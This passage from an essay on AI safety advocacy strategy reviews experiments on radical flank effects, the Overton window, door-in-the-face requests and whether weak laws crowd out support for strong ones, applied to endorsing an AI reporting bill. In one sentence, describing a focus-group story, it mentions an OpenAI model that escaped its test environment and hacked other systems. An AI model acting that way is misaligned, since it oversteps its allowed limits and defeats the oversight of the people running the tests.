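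Those differences could easily be chance. But if the four versions had about equal numbers of readers, the 95% confidence interval for the climate difference is roughly −2 to +5.5 points, which includes the 3.8-point effect of radical tactics. Including the people who read about radical tactics makes the estimate for demands more precise. That estimate is about half a point, and it rules out an effect as large as 3.8.

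The radical demands were also a weaker treatment than the radical tactics. Switching from moderate to radical raised participants' ratings of radicalness by 26 points for demands and by 46 for tactics. If the benefit to moderates grew in proportion to these ratings, radical demands would have added about 2 points, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably. I think the result is good evidence that demands matter less than tactics to people who read about a group once, but weak evidence that demands don't matter at all.

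Radical demands had a much clearer effect on the group making them, which lost support. In the animal rights experiment, support for the first group averaged 4.46 when its demands were moderate and 2.53 when they were radical. That drop was twice as large as the drop from radical tactics. Few people want to end all use of animals, so a group asking for binding limits on AI might lose much less. Still, the experiment gives little support for refusing a weaker proposal in order to help moderate groups, since the radical group lost a lot of support and the moderate group gained little or nothing.

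### A British result and an American one

Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, ran two similar experiments in 2021, before Simpson and colleagues had published theirs. Participants read an invented newspaper article about a larger protest group and a smaller one. The articles varied only the groups' tactics, so that both groups were nonviolent, both were violent, or only the smaller one was violent. This let the researchers test whether moderates gain support when there is also a violent group, and whether violent groups lose support when there is also a peaceful one.

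In the British experiment, 485 people read about protests against a university that had cut back on environmentally friendly food at its events. The violent protesters harassed people who ignored their petition, and a security guard was hurt at their demonstration. Support for the larger, nonviolent group averaged 4.12 out of 7 when the smaller group was violent and 3.36 when it was peaceful (d = 0.50). Support for the violent group was low whichever group it was paired with.

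The American experiment, with 455 people, was about a campaign to ban fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas, in Uintah County. Support for the moderates was only slightly higher when the other group was violent (d = 0.16), and the difference could be chance. Support for the violent group changed more, averaging 2.70 when the other group was also violent and 1.91 when it was peaceful (d = 0.54). Participants who cared most about the environment supported the moderates about half a point more when the other group was violent, but the researchers could not show that these people reacted differently from everyone else.

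Dasch and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that the American article said the two groups had split from a single group over tactics, which may have tied the moderates to the radicals in readers' minds. The experiments also differed in country, issue and recruitment, so this explanation is a guess. When the researchers adjusted ratings of each group for ratings of the other, the moderates gained and the radicals lost in both countries. I wouldn't put much weight on that result, because the articles had also changed the ratings used for the adjustment.

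The British result doesn't fit the contrast explanation well. Participants there rated the moderate group as slightly more extreme when the other group was violent (2.32 compared with 2.08), yet they also supported it more. Perhaps people who see two rival groups side with the better-behaved one. Dasch and colleagues emphasize a similar process, in which readers come to treat the moderates as people like themselves.

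Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans, using only the all-peaceful and mixed versions of the article. Support for the moderate group was almost identical in the two (d = 0.03, p = 0.86). Kane chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.50, so the result is evidence against an effect that large but not against one of 0.14. The participants were less conservative than the British ones, and more of them were men. Most ticked only one answer on a comprehension question with two correct answers.

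| Experiment | People compared | Effect of radical tactics on support for moderates (d) | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Dasch and colleagues, UK | 319 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Dasch and colleagues, US | 305 | 0.16 | No |
| Kane, US | 127 | 0.03 | No |

The British figure stands out, and the other four are compatible with a small gain. In an earlier plan to repeat the American experiment, Kane calculated that detecting an effect of 0.16 would take 615 people in each group. Neither the American experiment nor the replication had close to that many, so their null results are weak evidence against a small effect.

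### What extreme tactics cost the movement

Two of the three researchers behind the positive finding had earlier co-written *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), a well-known paper that reported a negative effect. In its six experiments, people supported movements less when their protests were more extreme, meaning highly disruptive or harmful to others. In one comparison, average identification with the movement was 2.70 after moderate protest and 2.48 after extreme protest. In most of the experiments, extreme protest also reduced support for the cause itself. The dilemma is that such protests can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

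The two findings are compatible because Feinberg and colleagues asked about the movement whose members had behaved badly, while Simpson and colleagues asked about a separate group that had not. A movement can lose support for its radicals and gain some for its moderates at the same time if the public sees them as different groups. Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for climate policy or willingness to eat less meat.

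Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes more recent climate experiments with similar results. Extreme protest reduced support for the activists involved. But in the second experiment, it made participants more concerned about climate change and more willing to act than moderate protest did. One of the researchers, Nylund, was surprised that support for the wider cause did not fall as it had in studies of other movements.

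Disruptive protest may be more likely to backfire for animal rights than for other causes. *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*, by the British research organization Social Change Lab, found that disruptive protests could worsen people's attitudes towards animals and make them less willing to help, at least in the short term. Social Change Lab warned against assuming that real protests would do lasting damage, because its other research suggested that the backlash fades. For that research, *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest*, it polled the public just before, just after and six months after activists disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race, in 2023.

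### What this means for refusing to endorse

The experiments give little direct support to advocates who cite the positive radical flank effect as a reason to hold out for a stronger proposal. Moderate groups gained support after radical groups used vandalism, threats and violence. None of the invented groups turned down a bill or criticized another group for backing one.

Even a proven effect might not help the group that refuses. The experiments measured support for the moderates, who in the AI example are the groups backing the reporting bill. More support for them might help that bill pass. A safety group that wants binding limits but prefers reporting to nothing would welcome this, but for a group that refused because it expects the reporting law to crowd out binding limits, the refusal would have backfired.

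A defender of refusal can reply that demands work slowly. Participants read a description once, for a few minutes, and answered questions immediately. A real group may repeat a demand for years until it sounds familiar, and some supporters of an AI pause expect this to happen. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public gives little weight to a group's stated aims because groups word them to look good, whereas blocking a road is something a group has actually done. Turning down a bill is also an action, and it means giving up whatever benefit the bill would have brought, so it might make a demand more convincing than a mission statement does.

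This reply is reasonable, but it only shows that the experiments don't rule out a slow effect. A gain for moderates might also fade, as the backlash against the horse-race protest did, and Simpson and colleagues think a longer gap between hearing about the two groups could make guilt by association more likely. Experiments on extreme policy options test more directly whether an extreme demand changes how people judge a milder one.

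A second reply is that refusals are aimed at legislators and their staff, who read bills and know what each group wants. Simpson and colleagues suggested that demands may matter more to committed activists than to the general public, and they could matter more to legislative staff too. All of these experimenters recruited members of the public online, so their results can't show whether that is true.

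The invented groups also had no history and no opponents. In a real campaign over AI, companies that oppose the reporting bill could tell legislators that its backers and the people demanding binding limits are the same movement. Simpson and colleagues expect this tactic to weaken the benefit to moderates, or even reverse it. They expect the benefit to grow if the moderates publicly distance themselves from the group that refused. A safety group that refuses to back the bill may find it hard to look separate if it shares staff, funders or a coalition name with the bill's backers.

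A gain of four points out of 100 in public support for an advocacy group is unlikely on its own to change a committee vote.

### Experiments on AI messages

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a radical AI group changes support for a moderate one. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal by Social Change Lab's director, noted that there was virtually no empirical research on mobilizing people around AI. PauseAI would be an obvious group to study, since it demands a treaty-backed pause in AI development and pursues it through lobbying and lawful protest. Its 2026 appeal for funds, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describes a London protest of 300 people as the largest AI safety protest to date. Most people have therefore probably never heard of the radical flank in AI, in which case it can't make other groups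 look moderate to them.

Researchers have instead tested which messages about AI motivate people. *From catastrophic to concrete*, which the Centre for Future Generations wrote with the Seismic Foundation and Blue State, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group.

Social Change Lab ran a randomized trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scale is relative, so extinction's score doesn't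 mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, over a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention.

A group that talks mainly about extinction would probably attract fewer supporters than one that talks about jobs or power bills. But a group can demand a pause or binding limits without giving extinction as its reason. It can refuse a weak bill and explain the refusal by pointing to children or jobs. The Forum post also cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. An AI group that demands stricter rules may therefore lose far less support than the invented animal rights group lost by demanding an end to meat.

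The post mentions one result closer to the question about flanks. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against some critics' fear that groups campaigning on extinction draw attention away from groups working on present problems. It doesn't show that people came to support either kind of group more.

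Some campaigners may combine the two kinds of message. In July and August 2026, Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story in favor of safety guardrails appealed to all of them. The story began with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and then turned to future catastrophes. Engagious did not randomly assign people to different versions, so the results don't show whether the order made the difference.

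A direct test of refusal would not be difficult to run. Participants could read about a reporting bill and the groups that back it, then learn that another safety group had endorsed the bill, said nothing, publicly declined to endorse it or campaigned against it. Researchers would then ask about support for the bill, its backers and binding limits. Detecting an effect of 0.14 between any two of these four versions would take about 800 people in each, or 3,200 in all, fewer than Social Change Lab recruited for its trial of AI messages.

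## Experiments on the Overton window and extreme demands

Campaigners who hold out for a strong measure often say they are shifting the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without serious political damage. They expect a demand for binding limits on AI to help even if no legislator takes it up, because it may change what people think of the reporting bill or of binding limits. Simpson and colleagues found no clear sign that radical demands raise support for moderate groups. But the Overton window concerns policies, and other researchers have directly tested how extreme demands affect support for those.

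### Overton's idea and the popular version

Joseph Overton, a senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea of the Overton window in the mid-1990s. As the Center explains it, the possible policies on an issue form a line. For education, the line runs from no government involvement to requiring every child to attend a federally controlled school. Almost no politician supports either end. Politicians choose from the policies in between that voters accept, such as regulated private schools or independent public charter schools, because they could lose votes by backing anything else. Lehman (2009), writing as the Center's president, recalled that he and his colleagues named the idea and that he built a presentation around it when Overton died in 2003.

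The Mackinac Center describes politicians as "more followers than they are leaders". A politician can move the window by endorsing something outside it, but this is rare, and the Center's staff call what may happen to those who try "Overton's Revenge". More often, the window moves because society's values slowly change. For example, federal law once banned the sale of alcohol, but virtually no politician would propose that now. Lehman argues in *The Overton Window* that advocates who aren't legislators can also shift the window by persuading the public, and wrote in another article that "the politicians will ultimately follow."

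This version gives a safety group good reason to argue for binding limits for years before any senator will sponsor them, but no reason to refuse the reporting bill in the meantime.

Many people now use Overton's name for a different theory. The journalist Matthew Yglesias calls it the "mutant" version in Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* and collects examples. The broadcaster Rachel Maddow told viewers in 2015 that the idea was to advocate "super-extreme positions" so that slightly less extreme ones would look plausible. Beautiful Trouble, a guide for activists, advised Americans who wanted a public health insurance option to promote the people demanding single-payer, a system in which the government insures everyone, so that the public option would look conservative. Overton had in mind advocates who want the bold policy and try to convince people that it is good, whereas the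 guide's activists want the mild policy, and for their purposes it doesn't matter whether the bold one makes sense.

The popular version of the Overton window idea combines three claims: that an extreme option makes a milder one look more moderate, that it leads more people to prefer the milder one, and that people come to accept the extreme option if they hear about it often enough. Researchers have good evidence on the first claim, some on the second, and very little on the third.

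### An extreme option beside a mild one

The contrast effect is the tendency to judge something as more moderate when it appears next to something more extreme. In *Centrist by Comparison* (2017), the political scientist Gabor Simonovits tested this effect in six survey experiments with about 4,000 participants in all, according to Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy*. Participants read a moderate liberal proposal and a moderate conservative one on the same issue. Some also read an extreme proposal.

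| Issue | Extreme liberal | Moderate liberal | Moderate conservative | Extreme conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | No limits | Somewhat easier | Somewhat harder | Complete ban |
| Welfare | Radical increase | Slight increase | Slight decrease | Abolition |
| Abortion | Always legal | Legal in most cases | Illegal in most cases | Complete ban |
| Federal minimum wage | $15.10 | $10.10 | Stay at $7.25 | $5.10 |

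On every issue, participants rated a moderate proposal as more centrist when they had also seen an extreme one from the same side. People who had read about abolishing welfare, for example, thought a slight cut was closer to the center. Participants also became more likely to prefer that side's moderate proposal to the other side's. Reason describes the effects as relatively small. Similarly, in three survey experiments in Israel, people saw a candidate as more centrist when a more extreme one appeared next to that candidate on the ideological spectrum.

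Preferences can change in this way even if nobody's own views do. Suppose that on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, a voter puts her own view at 4, having no AI law at 1, and the reporting bill at 8. She prefers no law, which is 3 points from her view, to the bill, which is 4 points away. Then she hears about a proposal to ban advanced AI, and the reporting bill starts to look like a 6. She now prefers the bill because it is only 2 points away. Simonovits found no evidence that the extreme proposals changed participants' own positions, which fits this account. The account also implies that contrast can sway only people whose views are somewhere in the middle. Someone who wants no AI law will still prefer no law, however mild the reporting bill looks.

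Kaisa Herne's earlier study, *Decoy Alternatives in Policy Choices* (1997), also found that some people reversed their preferences among stylized government programs, described by numbers, when she added another program to the list. Such choices differ greatly from a debate over a bill.

Simonovits's results are more encouraging for advocates of extreme demands than those of Simpson and colleagues, perhaps because his participants didn't learn who was proposing to abolish welfare. In a campaign, people usually hear an extreme proposal from a particular group, and their dislike of the group may cancel the benefit of contrasting the proposal with a milder one. Constituents may also hear about the proposal to ban AI but not the reporting bill, which leaves them nothing to compare it with.

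Moderate AI rules may not need much help from contrast with more extreme demands. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a June poll in which 1,007 likely US voters had to choose between policies for advanced AI. They chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever those were an option, and the option of no regulation always lost. A demand for a ban can't do much to make standards look acceptable to voters who already want them. This support may weaken once opponents campaign, though, and contrast might matter more then.

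### Whether repetition makes a demand acceptable

Survey experiments are too short to test whether repeating a demand works, but the history of the minimum wage suggests that it may. Simonovits defined an extreme policy as one far from what mainstream politicians supported at the time, and counted a minimum wage of $15.10 an hour as extreme. In his later essay, Yglesias used $15 as the moderate demand and an imaginary campaign for $50 as the extreme one. Workers had campaigned for $15 in the years between, which is consistent with the claim about repetition. But prices also rose over that period and several states passed $15 laws, so it is hard to tell how much the repeated demand contributed. Researchers have had to study slow changes like this in real debates, as some have done with Bill McKibben's influence on the debate over climate change.

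Experiments have shown that people express a stigmatized view more openly when they learn that it is popular. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) reports an experiment run shortly before the 2016 US election in states that Donald Trump was almost certain to win. Participants could authorize a donation to an anti-immigration organization, and they were less willing to do so if they thought someone might find out. Telling them that Trump was certain to win their state eliminated that reluctance. The news seems to have changed what people would do openly, rather than what they privately wanted.

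If AI policy works the same way, a group that repeats its demand for binding limits will achieve less than one that shows how many people already agree with it. A refusal to endorse the reporting bill would then be more persuasive if forty organizations joined it or it came with a poll. This is a guess based on an experiment about immigration, and legislators may respond differently from survey participants.

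Yglesias argues that the Overton window moves through persuasion. In 1991 same-sex marriage was somewhere between radical and unthinkable, and writers such as Andrew Sullivan spent the following years making the case for it. By 2003 many people were happy to support it, although it was not yet a winning position in elections. It later became law. He thinks demands that people find unreasonable can have the opposite effect. After activists called for abolishing the police, an effort to replace the Minneapolis police department collapsed, and Democratic leaders came to see even modest police reform as risky. He also thinks Trump's rhetoric made immigration restrictions look cruel instead of moderate, and notes that public support for immigration reached a record high.

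These are one commentator's interpretations of complicated events, and others differ. The writer Emily VanDerWerff cited the same Minneapolis pledge, before it fell apart, as evidence that the slogan was already working. Similar events may also move opinion in both directions at once. When a radical party first wins seats in a parliament, its sympathizers may feel their views have become respectable while its opponents feel a stronger need to resist.

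Slow Boring's main advice is to argue for bold policies only if they are good ones. This counts against a safety group that demands a ban for effect when it would be satisfied with reporting, but not against one that sincerely wants binding limits and can explain how they would work.

### Asking for too much and then retreating

Some advocates defend large demands as an opening bid. Psychologists have studied a simple form of this, the door-in-the-face technique, in which someone makes a large request, expects a refusal and then makes a smaller one. Cialdini and colleagues (1975) introduced it in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance*. SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time* recounts one of their experiments, in which assistants asked 72 students at Arizona State University to spend two hours showing some juvenile offenders around a zoo. Of the students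 who heard only this request, 17% agreed. The assistants first asked other students to volunteer regularly at a juvenile detention center for two years. All of them refused, and half then agreed to the zoo trip.

Cialdini and colleagues attributed this to the norm of reciprocity. The person asking appears to make a concession by moving to the smaller request, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return. They tested this explanation with a second experiment in which a different person sometimes made the smaller request. About a tenth of students agreed in that case, compared with over half when the same person made both requests and about a third when students heard only the smaller one.

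Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the first experiment with 410 people at the University of Cologne and found almost the same pattern. Participants agreed to the small request more often if they had first turned down the extreme one than if they had heard only the small request. Hearing another small request first was less effective than hearing the extreme one, which also suggests that the concession is the cause.

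Researchers at the University at Buffalo (2012) reviewed studies of the technique and found that it worked well for getting people to agree verbally but much less well for getting them to do what they had promised. Someone who has refused to lend $500 may agree to lend $20 and then never hand it over. Similarly, a senator could promise to strengthen a reporting bill and then put no effort into it.

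A safety group could use the technique by asking a senator for binding limits and, once she refuses, offering to endorse the reporting bill if she adds outside inspections. The group would have to retreat visibly and then honor the offer. A group that never accepts less than binding limits makes no concession, so the senator has nothing to reciprocate. Publishing minimum terms makes a threat believable, but it also makes retreat harder because accepting less becomes embarrassing.

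In the second experiment, people who had just refused one stranger were less likely to help the next. This is a problem for the idea that a radical group can make the extreme demand and leave the moderate one to another group. If one group demands a ban and another then asks for reporting, the second group hasn't conceded anything. The senator may still find the reporting bill more reasonable by contrast, but she has no reason to feel she owes its backers a favor.

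Unlike a student whom a stranger has stopped on campus, a senator deals with the same advocates repeatedly and has staff who can find out what they would accept. If she learns that the group asked for binding limits only so that it could back down, she will probably discount its next demand. Yglesias describes a more ordinary kind of retreat, in which the sponsor of a bill to allow more housing introduces an ambitious version and then amends it to meet other legislators' particular objections. Those legislators are willing to bargain because they accept that more housing is needed, whereas legislators who think the whole idea is stupid don't negotiate over its details.

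### Whether pause demands help modest AI bills

People worried about AI disagree about whether campaigning for a pause makes moderate proposals more acceptable. In a 2023 forum post, Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, complained that many colleagues privately wanted AI progress to stop but publicly backed milder measures to seem reasonable. They told people who felt constrained by the Overton window, "YOU ARE the Overton window". In their view, these public positions led outsiders to conclude that few experts wanted a stop, which made it harder to ask for one.

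They described this tactical silence as lying, and several commenters objected. One pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 as more achievable, provided they don't hide their preference. Another asked whether most of the silent people wanted AI progress to stop. If they didn't, speaking honestly would make the demand for a stop look less popular.

Leahy and Gabe also described what looks like a contrast effect. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, promoted responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. It presented them as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme option. The demand for a moratorium may therefore have made voluntary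 promises look moderate. Leahy and Gabe saw this as a defeat because they thought companies were using the promises to justify continuing development.

Some supporters of bolder demands argue that moderation has achieved little. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* points to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024 after fierce opposition, and asks whether the industry would let any worthwhile policy pass. It concludes that a pause should be a serious option even if advocates finally choose another policy. The failure of one modest bill is weak evidence for this, and opponents might have fought a stricter bill even harder.

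Critics of pause campaigns reply that industry lobbyists will quote the campaigns against modest bills. If a group has publicly called for a pause, a lobbyist can tell legislators that the group's reporting bill is the first step in a plan to give up America's technological lead. The lobbyist may also bring up the most alarming thing any pause supporter has said. Legislators have little time to study AI, so they rely on whether a proposal's backers seem credible and broadly agree with one another. These critics would rather ask for basic reporting and transparency, which are hard to argue against, and build on each success so that there is less left to ask for.

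Both arguments work only if a pause looks extreme. If it looks normal, it can't make the reporting bill seem mild by comparison, and quoting a group's support for it does the group little damage. A pause may not look very extreme to ordinary voters. In American polls in 2023, between 51% and 61% of respondents supported a pause on AI research. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute found that 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An off switch is a much weaker demand than a pause, but voters who want an off switch are unlikely to be shocked by the idea of stopping an AI system.

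If politicians simply followed public opinion, as Overton's model implies, figures like these would already have led to mandatory standards. Voters may care more about other issues, or legislators may be influenced more by companies than by polls. In either case, the advocates' main problem would be getting voters to act on what they already believe, and a more extreme demand would help only if it drew attention or recruited people.

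Pollsters could learn more by asking about strong and weak measures separately. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI development and support for banning advanced AI on separate seven-point scales, each averaging three questions. One question on the second scale concerned a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans. Someone who would accept either a slowdown or a ban can score high on both scales, but a question that made them choose between the two wouldn't show that they would accept either. Message tests such as the one in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compare reasons for worrying about AI, so they don't show how people react to demands of different strength.

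The range of AI proposals that prominent people support has clearly widened. Elmore's *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026) gives the example of the former White House AI czar, who said in 2025 that the government should "let the private sector cook". He later shared an op-ed arguing that AI development should stop immediately if the direst warnings from company leaders were true, and captioned it "Yes". Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, treats this as a sign of how fast the window is moving. But the op-ed's argument was conditional, so he could have agreed with it while thinking the warnings were false.

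By December 2026, Amodei had proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Critics called it too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal safeguards were in place. Amodei's plan was now the moderate option, although a slowdown had once been considered radical.

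Pause campaigners may deserve some credit for that, but AI systems also became far more capable during those years. A 2026 post on the forum page of Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI, attributes a sudden opening of the Overton window to events that followed a resignation. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* gives a compatible reason to campaign early: only a movement that already exists can use the opportunities that events create.

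## Experiments on whether a weak measure reduces support for a strong one

A safety group may refuse to back the reporting bill because it expects the bill to satisfy voters, as TheClean.org feared the 2009 climate bill would. Researchers have looked for this loss of support for stronger measures mostly in climate policy. Other researchers in that field have found weak measures that seem to have made stronger ones easier to pass.

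### A nudge and a carbon tax

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Fordham University ran the most direct test in 2019. Their weak measure was a nudge, a policy that steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. Power companies would enroll customers in a renewable energy plan by default but let them opt out. The strong measure was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions, which would cut emissions far more.

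In the first experiment, 201 people from Mechanical Turk read about both policies and imagined that they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% adopted the tax. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% adopted the tax, alone or with the nudge.

In three later experiments, some participants decided on the strong measure before they read about the weak one, and others did the reverse. The researchers also tested a second pair of policies, in which the weak measure enrolled workers in a savings plan by default and the strong one expanded Social Security, the US public pension, through higher contributions.

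| Participants | Strong measure | Support without the weak measure, or before hearing of it | Support with it | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| 800 online, tax described mildly | Carbon tax | 72% | 63% | No |
| Same survey, costs stressed | Carbon tax | 46% | 38% | No |
| 802 online, green energy nudge | Carbon tax | 45% | 26% | Yes |
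| Same survey, retirement nudge | Carbon tax | 44% | 44% | No |
| 1,208 online | Carbon tax | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Same survey | Social Security | 59% | 41% | Yes |
| 641 policy school alumni | Carbon tax | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Same survey | Social Security | 64% | 54% | No |
| 757 online | Carbon tax | 70% | 60% | No |

Support for the strong measure fell in every comparison where the two measures addressed the same problem. In the environmental comparisons, it fell by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, about twice the gain that Simpson and colleagues found for moderate groups. It also fell among the alumni, who are the closest these experiments come to legislative staff, since over half had held a job that influenced public policy.

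The retirement nudge didn't change support for the carbon tax, so participants weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies. Deciding on the tax first also didn't reduce support for the nudge. The researchers think people want the problem solved but dislike paying for it, so they readily believe that a cheap solution will work. In most of the experiments, participants rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax. But the nudge also reduced support for the tax among people who knew that the tax would do more.

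Part of the drop may have a simpler explanation: the nudge gave participants an alternative to the tax that was better than nothing. In the first experiment, the researchers told participants that nothing else would pass if they rejected everything on offer. Someone who wanted action on climate but disliked the tax might choose the tax when the alternative was nothing, and the nudge alone when that was available. She could do so without being fooled or becoming complacent. A weak law can likewise improve a legislator's alternative to a strong one.

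### Telling people how little the weak measure does

The last experiment in the table had two more versions. In one, participants read about the nudge first and learned that its total effect would be small and that most carbon emissions come from other sources. Support for the tax was 72%, compared with 60% among those who read about the nudge without this information. In the other, participants learned that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes, and support was 73%.

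Telling participants that the nudge had a small effect barely changed support for it, which was 79% with that information and 82% without. Emily Ho, one of the researchers, concluded that governments can use nudges without undermining stronger policies if they set realistic expectations.

In the second experiment, stressing that the tax would raise the price of heating, transport and other goods cut support for it by 26 percentage points, about three times as much as offering the nudge did. Opponents who talk about the cost of a strong law may therefore reduce support for it more than a weak law would.

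### Household effort and company promises

People may also feel that they have done enough themselves. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people there for *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). Half read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. The rest either read about the campaign without a checklist or read nothing about it.

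*Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) reports that people who filled in a checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. They also thought individual action mattered more than government action. Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who hadn't received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most.

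Werfel argues that the checklist made people think they had made enough progress. This fits his finding that a list with only one very easy action had no effect. He also tested whether feeling morally good made people oppose government action, but the results were inconclusive. People who ticked a box agreeing that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, which is harder to explain because agreeing with a statement saves no energy.

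Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a similar result among 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who read about the importance of individual climate action were less supportive of climate policy for agriculture.

Promises by companies are more like a weak law than a household's electricity savings are. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Learning that companies had adopted modest voluntary environmental programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A reporting law would cover the whole industry from the start, so it might reassure people at least as much. The activists' reaction suggests that a movement's own members might also push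 less for a strong law after a weak one passes.

### Evidence against crowding out

Other researchers have found almost no effect of this kind. *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined studies of whether encouraging one green behavior changes others. On average, support for environmental policy fell by 0.01 standard deviations, and intentions to take further green actions rose slightly, by 0.17.

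Geiger, Brick and colleagues (2021), in *More green than gray?*, covered 38 studies with 26,613 participants and found strong evidence that encouraging one green behavior has no effect on others. They didn't measure policy support, so their result is only indirect evidence about crowding out, but it weakens the general idea that people who have done one good thing feel free to stop.

Both meta-analyses are about personal behavior. They give good reason to doubt that Werfel's result would hold widely, but they provide little evidence about the nudge experiments, in which participants compared two government policies.

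*Moderating spillover* reports experiments in which thinking about one's own green behavior rarely reduced support for a green policy. It did so only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals instead of industry. This is encouraging for advocates of binding limits on AI, because most voters would see those limits as mainly a burden on a few large companies, whereas a carbon tax raises everyone's heating bill. If people give up on a strong measure because they dislike paying for it, a reporting law should reduce support for binding limits less than a nudge reduces support for a carbon tax. Opponents could change this by persuading voters that the limits would deprive them of jobs or useful products.

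Sunstein (2023), a legal scholar who has long advocated nudges, argues that no empirical evidence supports the claim that helping individuals makes systemic reform less likely. His conclusion is too strong if it includes public support for reform, which the nudge experiments measured. It is easier to defend if it covers only actual reforms, since none of these researchers traced a failed law to an earlier nudge.

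Surveys can also miss crowding out, because people may still tell pollsters they want a strong law after they stop marching for it. Protest similarly declined after the 1963 nuclear test ban.

### How a weak measure becomes a stepping stone

By contrast, research on policy sequencing, the order in which governments adopt measures, gives a reason to accept a weak measure. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner point out in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization* that most policies to promote clean technology came before carbon pricing. In California and the European Union, these early policies built up businesses with an interest in cutting emissions and made the technology cheaper.

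*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes how an early policy can make a stricter one possible. Several barriers limit how strict a policy can be: its cost, the balance between groups that gain and lose, the capacity of government agencies, and the worry that other places will do nothing. The most restrictive barrier sets the limit. If an early policy eases that barrier, the next policy can be stricter, up to the limit set by the next most restrictive barrier.

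Germany's support for renewable energy shows the steps:

1. In 2000, the government guaranteed producers of renewable power a fixed price for years ahead and a connection to the grid. Solar power was then so expensive that it needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour.
2. The guarantee created a protected market in which companies could learn to build and install the technology more cheaply. Costs fell sharply, though by 2017 global markets were driving most of the decline.
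3. Manufacturers and investors who profited from the policy became a lobby for it, against the large utilities that had resisted it.
4. The government raised its target for renewable electricity from 20% by 2020 to 30%, and then set one of at least 80% by 2050.
5. When the surcharge that paid for all this rose by almost half in a year, the government moved toward auctions to hold down costs. It also exempted many energy-intensive companies from some or all of the surcharge, which kept them from turning against the policy.

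Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* calls the joint growth of industry and policy a "green spiral", a term from the political scientist Nina Kelsey. In California, the growing clean energy industry helped defend the state's climate law against a 2010 ballot initiative.

The history is persuasive about Germany, but Pahle and colleagues chose Germany and California because they were among the world's leaders in climate policy, so the study leaves out places where a weak measure wasn't followed by a stronger one. They acknowledge that it is very difficult to prove that an earlier policy removed a barrier and that a stricter one passed as a result. *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) addressed this selection problem by examining the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found that sequences leading toward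 carbon pricing were a consistent pattern. But governments might adopt easy policies first in any case, so the order alone doesn't show that the easy ones helped.

### Swiss voters and carbon prices

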